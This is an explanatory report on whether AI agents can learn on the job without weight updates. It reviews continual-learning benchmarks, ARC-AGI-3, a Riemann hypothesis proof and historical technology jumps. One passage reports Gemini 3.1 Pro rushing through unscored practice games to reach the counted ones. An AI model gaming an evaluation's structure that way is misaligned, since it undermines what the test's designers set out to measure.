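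The reason is that the subject is "a giant pile of interrelated concepts". A typical sentence in a textbook connects one unfamiliar idea with another. Weeks of studying the book change a student's brain, so sentences that were gibberish in the first week make sense in the fourth. A frozen model produces each token in a single pass through its layers. On the next pass it has the same weights and reads the textbooks "with fresh eyes", along with whatever it has written so far. Byrnes argues that if the books were gibberish to the model before, its own notes are too. Similarly, the student's later notes wouldn't have helped her much before she had studied.

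The number of layers matters because information within one pass travels only from earlier layers to later ones. Some ideas depend on others. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If each new idea takes a few layers to work out, the model runs out of layers before it reaches the ideas that depend on many others. A longer context window lets the model read more text but doesn't add layers.

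One commenter disagreed, arguing that written reasoning can contain far more steps than a single pass, because each token a model writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first layer on the next pass. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and later read it instead of deriving the idea again. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write such explanations and to notice when one hadn't worked. Byrnes replied that textbooks are already full of good explanations, and that the model's own would just be a few more pages of textbook.

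Nobody has run the experiment. As indirect evidence, Byrnes says that models did worse on unusual private code with many interlocking parts, and that mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new concepts. His argument also does not apply to most jobs. A client's history and an employer's habits are new facts, but they involve familiar ideas, so a model can read about them without learning a new subject. The commenter added that even AI research may need few new concepts, because statistics, optimisation and programming are in the training data.

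The argument applies best to open-ended science, where researchers invent concepts and then build others on top of them. Even there, frequent releases might help. Once somebody has written up a new concept clearly, the developer can train the next model on it, and that model will have it in its weights. So even if a frozen model couldn't work through the whole series of concepts in one project, successive models might do so a few concepts at a time, with months between weight updates.

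### What models did in 2026 with fixed weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model used weight-based learning after deployment in early 2026. Cursor has since described its frequent updates to Composer, but Anthropic has announced nothing similar for Claude. Claude's 2026 results are therefore a fair indication of how much a model can do without weight-based learning after deployment.

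The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance jobs well enough for a paying client. It consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

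| Date | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Some of the increase came from changes outside the model. By July, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while its competitors could spend $50. Neither the extra checking nor the better models involved lasting learning from earlier projects.

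This is strong evidence for Greenblatt's side of the argument with Patel. In October 2025, one could have explained the 2.5% figure by saying that agents can't learn on the job. Better training and checking then removed much of the failure while the weights stayed fixed during use, so something else must have caused that part of it. A learning method that appeared now could not produce those gains again.

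Anthropic's models have also done well in one company's peculiar code, where Byrnes would expect them to struggle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* quotes a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. No context window can hold nearly that much code, so the model must have worked through it in parts. But a large migration may repeat one kind of change many times, and so need less understanding of the whole than one would expect from its size.

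#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result came in November, when Claude, guided by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the work from 6 October to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting 2035. The proof came nine years earlier than they predicted and needed no announced breakthrough in continual learning.

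The proof was written in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran those checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The files contain about 17 million lines, which even at five tokens a line would fill a million-token window 85 times. Nearly all of the proof therefore had to sit outside the window at any given moment, and the files in effect served as external memory.

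Lean makes this kind of memory unusually dependable. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, a model can use it by name without rereading the proof or checking it for an earlier copy's mistakes. The model also doesn't have to choose which reasons to write down, because the file contains all of them. In office work, by contrast, no program can confirm that a note such as "the client prefers short reports" is true, or that it was true only of one report in March.

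How far the proof counts against Byrnes depends on how much of it was new, because his prediction concerned ideas that are absent from the weights. The proof is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can do important mathematics. But Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of an older one by Stepanov, and it draws on a large amount of existing mathematics that was presumably in Claude's training data. Alpöge also says that he guided the work to the right starting point before Claude pulled ahead, so for part of those six weeks the collaboration included a person who was learning as he worked.

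#### Months in one job

Neither result involved a job that lasts for months. Each project in the Remote Labor Index starts from a written brief, for a client the agent works for only once. The proof took six weeks, but it had one fixed goal and a perfect test of success. An employee's goals change, and the tests of success are vague. Much of an employee's value in the sixth month comes from knowing particular people and past mistakes.

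Epoch AI, a research group, has come a little closer by giving models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That fits Patel's view but doesn't prove it, because a model can fall short through bad judgement as well as through ignorance of how Epoch does things. To separate the two, someone would have to keep an agent in one position for six months with good notes, then compare its work at the end with that of an identical agent that had just started.

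In the meantime, better frozen models could make the remaining overhang larger in such jobs. An agent that does a day's work badly gains little from remembering it, but if an agent does the work very well and lacks only the memory of previous days, a modest improvement in learning might be enough for an employer to give it the whole job. Notes may well provide that improvement before continual learning does.

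## What tests of learning from experience have found

Since June 2026, researchers have tested whether agents learn from experience by giving one agent a series of related problems and comparing it with an identical agent that does the same problems without the benefit of the earlier ones. In the first results, experience helped only a little. By the end of 2026, a few models were improving with practice at one board game almost as much as people did, with no change to their weights. These tests were all much shorter than six months, and nobody has yet compared an agent that has spent that long in a job with a newcomer.

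### Why an ordinary benchmark can't show learning

Most benchmarks consist of unrelated problems, so what a model works out on one would rarely help with the next, and the software resets the model between problems anyway. A high score therefore shows what the model could do before the test began. Even when related problems are given in sequence, a rising score doesn't prove that the model is learning, because the later problems may be easier.

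*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run the system keeps what it has seen so far, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. An easy problem is easy in both runs, so the difference between the scores is the learning gain.

A system that already scores 90% without experience has little room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gain by the room available:

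normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

One test has 40 questions about a database, each worth up to one point. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 points with its experience and 8.20 without it. That gain of 13.85 points was 43.6% of the 31.8 points it could have gained. A stronger model that earned 30 points in both runs would rank first by score, although it had learned nothing.

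### Six tasks with hidden rules

Continual Learning Bench tests agents in six fields: fixing software bugs, tracking radio transmitters, predicting survival rates for an invented disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. In each field, the problems share useful patterns that the agent isn't told about. For example, one poker opponent calls every bet. Some radio transmitters go silent for long periods, so an agent that looks only at the latest scan will miss them. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that a person who remembered earlier problems would get better at it.

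The database contains reviews of Amazon products, and its table and column names are disguised. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns more for a correct answer if it uses fewer of them. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are can answer a later question about them with a single query.

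After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one, so an agent that relies on its notes will keep reading old prices without getting an error message. They also rename one table, delete some of its rows and add a replacement. Agents often held on to early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

The best of the twelve systems captured 25.4% of the available gain, averaged over the six tasks. It had no special memory and kept the whole history in the context window. The table compares it with some of the others. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

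| How the system remembers | Model | Share of available gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

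Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad and ACE, but with GPT-5.4 the gains from Mem0 and from the full history were nearly equal. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has slightly different figures, with Mem0 ahead by 22.4% to 18.9%. (Snorkel AI is a data company that helped build the benchmark.) In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, so it doesn't show whether newer models learn better.

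Keeping the full history has an advantage when it fits in the context window, because the agent never has to guess which details will matter. Notes can also hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of winnings) with no memory, 340 with the full history and 115 with its own notepad. Yet in sales forecasting, the same model with the same notepad had the largest gain of any system, about three quarters of what was available. Pham and colleagues found that the value of lesson files varied similarly, which makes it hard to say in general whether notes work.

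The gains were largest in the radio monitoring, sales forecasting and database tasks, where an agent can make substantial progress by keeping data and a few facts about where things are. Gains were small or inconsistent in the software and poker tasks. In the survival task, most systems learned almost nothing because they had to combine five studies that used different variables and each over-represented a different kind of patient. Current agents seem to learn well when the lesson could be written in one line, and badly when they have to piece it together from conflicting evidence.

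The 25.4% figure probably makes the systems look worse than they were. From the first scan, the radio task counts channels that don't start broadcasting until much later, so no learner could earn full marks early on. In the database task, full marks require answering without any exploratory queries, but even an agent that knew the database perfectly would need one to count its rows. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks, which would help show how much of the gain a person could capture.

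### Gaining a skill and keeping it

Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain into two parts to see how well it keeps old lessons and how well it picks up new ones. They treat the gain on the first problem after conditions change as a sign of what the system has kept, because only older experience can help there. On later problems, the system also has fresh feedback, so the gain mostly shows how fast it adapts.

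Few systems both adapted quickly and carried over much of what they had learned from one set of conditions to the next. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less. Claude Code and most of the full-history systems adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with a full history got almost no benefit from older experience when conditions changed, even though that experience was still in its context window.

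An agent in the sales task shows how this happens. After one forecast scored 0.945 out of 1, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it predicted sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. That forecast scored 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated sales of the same bed frame, and predicted that they would rise by about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Each time, it gave the latest result more weight than everything it had already seen about demand in New York. Sutskever's example of a model that alternates between two bugs follows the same pattern, and a more permanent memory would be little help in either case.

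Agents can also lose abilities without any change to their weights. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, then retests the main agent on tasks from earlier stages. The benchmark has 802 tasks in 17 sequences. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% after the researchers added more helpers. The model was the same, but it apparently made worse choices when it had more options.

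This mechanism differs from catastrophic forgetting, and its effects are probably easier to reverse, since somebody can remove a confusing tool. But an agent that saves a new skill file or tool every day could still become less reliable at the jobs it started with, unless it also gets better at finding the right ones or deleting the wrong ones.

### Ten attempts at a board game

Epoch AI tests learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness and completing missions. Few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to have memorised a good strategy. It also needs little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part that Epoch uses, and may need dozens of attempts to master the game.

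According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the current version of the test gives an agent ten playthroughs. The first eight are practice, and the score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the agent completes in the better of the last two. The agent knows this from the start, and it can read the rules, look up cards and keep a directory of notes. Software summarises the context window several times in each playthrough, so the agent retains specific lessons only if they are in its notes or a summary.

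Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert completed. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Epoch saw no sign that models' ability to learn had improved over that year.

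The agents used their practice poorly. Before each game, a player builds a deck of cards, and the best decks can earn perhaps twice as much as the worst. A sensible learner would try many decks, but Opus 4.8 tried only a fraction as many as the older Opus 4.1. The agents also kept taking avoidable "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck and ends each in-game day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and about 3.5 for random play. In one long run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

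Later in July, Epoch started to measure learning directly. It gave a second group of agents only two playthroughs, both scored, and told them to do their best immediately:

learning score = best of the last two games after practice − best of two games without practice

At first, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means that agents with eight practice games did worse than agents with none. Epoch attributes this to bad notes.

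By October this had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models completed two to three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou writes that the latest results show the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

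Epoch ran the human comparison in July and August with 15 people who had varied experience of the game. It paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, and gave them the same rules and a text version of the game. Thirteen finished, and the best completed all 21 objectives. For people, Epoch subtracted the score on their first two games from the score on their last two, because each person can play the game for the first time only once. People may have held back in the early games because those didn't count, which would exaggerate their learning. Epoch saw little sign of this in the records.

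Ten playthroughs take a person roughly 20 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Patel's editor improves over six months, so the game covers only the start of that period. It is still the closest match yet between people and models learning the same unfamiliar task from their own mistakes, and a few months earlier the models had shown no improvement.

#### One overpowered card

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the game than any earlier model. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Astra had found that one card let it avoid most of the difficulty of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had also relied on this card. Earlier models had played it without discovering how much it could do.

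Epoch considers this a legitimate way to win, but it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick, so it banned the card on 22 September. It reran Astra and three other recent models under the new rule. The ban made no significant difference to the other frontier models Epoch checked, so their scores should still be comparable with older ones.

The episode shows how learning can improve suddenly. A trick like this fits in one line of notes and helps in every later game. Managing fatigue well is more like a skill, because it takes many small decisions that depend on the situation. A perfect score also doesn't show how much Astra learned, since it might have seen the card's potential while reading the rules, before it had played. In that case the jump would come from its reasoning, and its learning score could still be low.

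#### What the auditors criticised

Epoch paid an outside firm, Generality Labs, to examine the benchmark in July. The auditors praised the game but were less happy with it as a test of continual learning. They wrote that it "may measure continual learning" but that its failure to bring out what the models could do weakened it. Agents left contradictions in their notes, which they filled with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each summary, using the same summarising method for every model and allowing many more playthroughs.

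Epoch declined most of this. It wants to know how models behave with the tools customers get, and it considers keeping orderly notes part of the ability being tested. It had tried 18 playthroughs and found that the extra practice made little difference. The auditors also wanted tests with notes or summaries switched off, and the two-playthrough comparison partly serves that purpose.

Some of Epoch's own results support the auditors. When Epoch made the software summarise at 250,000 tokens instead of near the context window's limit, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Each change equals two to three objectives, about as large as most of the learning scores in October. A setting unrelated to a model's ability to learn can therefore hide several months of progress or be mistaken for it. The later improvement is harder to explain this way, because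 Epoch had fixed its settings by then, but the early zeros may have understated the models' ability to learn.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning within one environment

ARC-AGI-3 tests a quicker kind of learning. It consists of small computer games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. What the player learns on one level helps on the next. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

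The table shows the leading scores since then. The standard setup lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses throughout a game. ARC Prize also tests some models in a setup adapted to the developer's own software, which can preserve the model's reasoning from one action to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier models | under 1% | under 1% |
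| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the dates and the best listed scores from July onwards. Mowshowitz's reviews of the two November models, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, give the models' scores on the standard setup.

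ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand it had invented. This is fairly impressive in-context learning, but the learning ends when the game ends. The test doesn't show whether a model that has played fifty games is better at the fifty-first.

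Models that did well on puzzles could still do badly on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require no exploration, in the same month that it scored 7.8% on the games. In November, a smaller model from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games.

Much of the difference came from memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official test. OpenAI ran the same model with its reasoning preserved and older material summarised, and reported a higher score than Opus 5's. Opus 5 had led with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% and the run's cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work things out again.

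This is a small example of an overhang. The model's weights already contained the ability to win these games, and the ability appeared as soon as retention improved. However, the test had removed a means of retention that OpenAI's customers could already use, so the ability was missing only from the official score. The example suggests that retention can matter a great deal to a capable model, and it shows how quickly a developer will supply it when the fix requires only ordinary software.

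### Smooth or sudden?

Both series look sudden on a scale of years. Epoch saw no improvement in learning between models from mid-2025 and mid-2026, and then learning scores rose from about zero to nearly human level within months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79% in less than eight months, and the steepest rise came in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September.

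Measured in months, the rise came in several steps, through ordinary model releases from different developers. None of them announced a new method of continual learning at the time. Someone outside these companies who checked the scores every month would have seen the change coming by August in one test and October in the other. Some of the steepness also comes from the tests, since a score that starts at zero and stops at 100% has to rise quickly at some point if it rises within a year. If ARC Prize adjusted its standard setup between July and September, that would also explain some of the rise.

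Neither change can be expressed as a number of years' progress, because both measures started near zero, where AI Impacts' method gives an infinite answer. But learning doesn't seem to have jumped while everything else stayed on trend. During the same months, Claude's score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects don't depend on earlier ones, more than doubled. Epoch has noticed that more capable models tend to take better notes and learn more from practice.

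On Continual Learning Bench, stronger models weren't reliably better learners in the first half of 2026. With full histories, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 captured more of the available gain than Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash captured 16.4% while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 6.2%. The later board game results suggest that general capability and learning ability have since become more closely linked, perhaps because developers began to train models for long tasks with notes. The evidence so far fits an ability that improves along with models in general, though faster than most abilities, and doesn't look like the sudden addition of one missing component.

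### Why these scores reveal little about weight updating

No model's weights changed during any of these tests. Asawa and colleagues didn't evaluate any method that updates weights, though they would like others to submit some. In Epoch's game, models can retain lessons only through notes and summaries. The scores therefore measure substitutes for weight updates, and a forecaster who expects weight updates to produce a jump could accept all of them.

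Some of the unclaimed three quarters of the gain in Continual Learning Bench is out of reach for any learner, and the rest has several causes, so the whole shortfall can't be treated as the size of the overhang. An agent may fail to notice a pattern, fail to record it, or record it and then not apply it. In the survival task, one agent had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies, but decided that they belonged to "a different study schema" and gave 28 groups of patients the same forecast. Updating the agent's weights might have made the earlier studies easier to draw on, but it wouldn't obviously have corrected the agent's view that they were irrelevant.

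Epoch came closest to separating these causes when it gave agents a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The agents no longer had to notice or record lessons themselves, but they still completed only two to three and a half more objectives, well short of the expert's 20. That looks like Patel's saxophone lesson, in which good instructions don't produce a good player, and it is the best evidence in these tests that weights might matter. The evidence is weaker now because Epoch later wrote a more specific guide with step-by-step instructions and scores improved by more, so part of the problem was the original advice.

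The tests are also too short to favour weight updating. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, and the histories mostly fit in a context window. Storing lessons in the weights should help most when an agent has more experience than any window can hold, as it would after a year of work. It is unclear whether a model that nearly matches people after ten games would still do so after two hundred.

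A direct test would run one model through the same long series of tasks twice at equal cost, once with good notes and once with both notes and weight updates. The difference between the two learning gains would show how much weight updates add. The Berkeley comparison of update methods did something like this, but mostly with a small model, and only frontier models can make much progress on the tasks in Continual Learning Bench. Outside researchers can't change the weights of the strongest closed models because they can use them only through the developers' servers. The best open models are now only some months behind and could probably do the tasks, so outsiders could now run the experiment, though it would be expensive.

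## Whether the ability to learn would arrive suddenly or in stages

Over a few months of ordinary model releases, Epoch's agents began to benefit from practising a board game. A method for updating weights might arrive more suddenly. It could do more harm than good until it was nearly finished, or be so simple that every developer adopted it within weeks. The company that found it might also keep it secret.

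### Weak versions first

Patel predicts a huge discontinuity, but he expects plenty of warning. AI companies compete, so they have reason to release any advance quickly, and he thinks customers will get a "broken early version of continual learning" well before they get a system that learns as people do.

The two predictions partly conflict. Patel rated models five out of ten at his editing tasks. Suppose a half-working learner would score seven and a finished one nine. Once customers have the half-working version, the finished one adds two points instead of four. The jump would stay large only if the early version were barely better than current models, or if the finished one followed within a few months.

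*AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years that a group of forecasters published in 2025, also has learning arrive in stages, which one of its co-authors described in a comment on Patel's essay. The leading company adds a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. This "janky unprincipled solution" appears in early 2027, and better methods replace it by the middle of that year.

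Each increase in update frequency saves less time than the last. With weekly updates, the average delay before a model learns a lesson is three and a half days. Daily updates cut that to twelve hours, and hourly updates would save less than another twelve. In March 2026, Cursor's five-hour update cycle was already faster than the scenario's daily one, and its measured gains were small. How much the model learns from each update therefore seems to matter more than how often it updates.

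The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general case for stages in a 2018 essay. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI system would have nearly as large an effect, so the world would already be changing fast when the full version arrived. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion.

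Christiano's test for this gradual path is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A path that counts as gradual can still be very fast, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

For continual learning, the second step depends on whether partial learning is useful, and so far it has been. Companies pay for agents that keep imperfect notes, and Cursor considered its small gains worthwhile. The argument is weaker for weight updating in general, because many experimental methods discard everything learned once a document ends, or damage the model's other abilities.

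### Versions that almost work

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology come first but argues that their effects are disproportionately small. A precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, yet earlier experiments had produced little net power. Yudkowsky also argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

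The history of flight shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that planes couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes kept getting faster while their range was too short, and the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest regular liner.

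The overhang argument is similar, with retention in place of range and skill within a session in place of speed. If models keep getting more skilful but still don't retain what they learn from each day's work, the first one that does could be far more capable than any earlier model.

However, only the record for crossing the ocean jumped in 1919. The general airspeed record did not jump by more than ten years' worth of progress until 1956, and armies had used planes over shorter distances throughout the First World War. Similarly, an agent that remembers for a week would be useful before there is one that remembers for a year. The number of six-month jobs that AI systems can do might therefore rise suddenly even if the length of job they can handle rises steadily.

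People who track the right measure can sometimes predict such a jump. Grace notes that any unpowered missile with enough range to cross the Atlantic must travel extremely fast. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so a careful observer in the 1950s could have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons would leap once rockets had the range. For continual learning, the equivalent would be to track whether the gains from practice last for ten games, then fifty, then two hundred.

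#### When updates do more harm than good

Weight updating has its own threshold, because it is useful only if an agent gains more from new lessons than it loses through forgetting. A modest improvement in the method can therefore turn a useless product into a valuable one. Suppose each weekly update makes an agent 2% better through new lessons and 3% worse through forgetting. The agent gets about 1% worse every week, so developers would have no reason to ship the method. If researchers then cut the loss from forgetting to 1%, the agent gets about 1% better each week, which compounds to about 68% over a year.

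That would look sudden to anyone counting products that update their weights, but the agent would have improved by only 1% after the first week. Crossing the threshold mainly speeds up improvement. A jump would also require a backlog of training data. For example, a developer that had saved a year of work records might run all 52 weekly updates in a few days. Cursor's experience suggests this would give less than the full 68% improvement, because the older records would no longer match the model's behaviour.

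Note-taking by Epoch's agents has already crossed a threshold of this kind. The notes sometimes did harm at first, but they came to help the leading models. The change was quick, but it took several releases, and the first gains were moderate. The threshold for weight updates probably also differs from job to job, since a narrow programming tool can forget more than a general assistant can and still be useful. If so, companies would start using updates in one product after another.

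### A simple method that spreads at once

AI Impacts describes an argument for sudden progress that resembles Buterin's magic trick. If a valuable technology is simple, researchers might discover it in very few steps, so each step would bring a lot of progress. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps.

Researchers who work on continual learning mostly expect the ability to arrive in more than one step. According to Transformer, Karpathy thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. Ali Behrouz, *Nested Learning*'s lead author, told an investor that its results might be enough to get there, "but I doubt that". Liu said the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

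An idea that sounds simple can also take a long time to get working. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, came from using reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. Patel notes that about two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and takes this as a sign that harder problems will take even longer.

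Once a method for continual learning worked, it could spread quickly, since the computers already exist and converting a model may take only hours or days. AI Impacts doubts that fast copying is enough to cause a jump. A company can send a new audio player to millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was slightly worse. Similarly, a model that updated its weights would replace a frozen model that relies on notes, so the jump would be large only if notes worked much worse than updating weights.

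The copying argument is stronger when copies pool what they learn, because each copy of a learner can then improve the others, unlike copies of an audio player. The advantage could depend on how many computers run the model, and a developer with millions of users might gain much more from the same method than one with a few thousand. But the copies would first have to gather the experience, and slow feedback and confidential records would limit how fast they could.

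### Progress inside a company

The argument for stages depends on companies releasing the models they have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. More than two dozen sources told the news outlet Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources also described debates inside the companies, some of them about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

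A delay before release can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company improves an internal model every month for a year before releasing it, its staff see gradual progress but the public sees the whole year's improvement at once. The Riemann hypothesis may be a partial example. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, so forecasters who expected a proof in 2035 had been judging AI by weaker models. It's hard to say how much of their error came from this.

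Public test scores could also rise smoothly after a sudden advance, because a company might release the new technology slowly, perhaps by limiting it to selected customers or by offering only narrow products built on it. Mills describes a proposal of the second kind, in which companies keep the strongest models internal and outsiders use them through products for business, science and mathematics.

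The unreleased models are reportedly strong in reasoning, mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. The article shows that a hidden advance in continual learning is possible, but Mills's sources did not mention learning on the job, so the article gives no evidence that one exists.

Secrecy would also weaken the mechanism Patel expects to produce a jump. A model used only by its developer's staff would learn their jobs, which are mostly programming and AI research. It would get no experience in accounting firms or hospitals, so it couldn't learn every job in the economy at once. The gains could still be large in AI research, where a company would have the records and a reason to use them.

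### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technology trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The trends come from about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

The researchers found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends, and a jump of a century or more in 15. Some of those trends were too noisy or short for a jump to mean much. Twelve trends had a jump of a century or more that clearly departed from the earlier pattern, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

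The researchers collected suggestions of technologies that seemed to have jumped, then looked for measures with enough historical data. This selection favors trends with jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump. Even in this selection, the chance that a given trend had a clear century-sized jump was about 0.1% per year, or roughly 1% per decade.

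| Development | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
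| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | none above ten years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | none above ten years |

The telegraph complicates the argument for stages, because the early version caused the jump even though it worked badly. The first cable lasted about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. According to Grace, a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The next working cable came eight years later. A first attempt at continual learning could similarly far exceed earlier systems on one measure and still be a poor choice for most work.

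Jumps were also more common in trends about single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever developers are directly trying to improve. Most AI benchmarks reset the model between problems, so for years developers had little reason to compete on learning from experience. That ability could rise suddenly, as it did in Epoch's game, without a matching jump in the overall usefulness that customers pay for.

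The study is less informative about jumps of the size that matters most for AI. If task length doubles every five months, ten years of progress is 24 doublings, an increase of almost 17 million times. A jump worth three years would be alarming, but AI Impacts would not have counted it because it falls short of ten years. For example, the study lists computer chess among the trends without a substantial jump, even though one program was several years ahead.

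### Reasoning models as a precedent

Reasoning models are the closest recent comparison. They added a new way to improve models that already had broad knowledge, as continual learning would. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and every other leading developer went on to build reasoning models.

METR's measure of task length covers the years before and after. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths to find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

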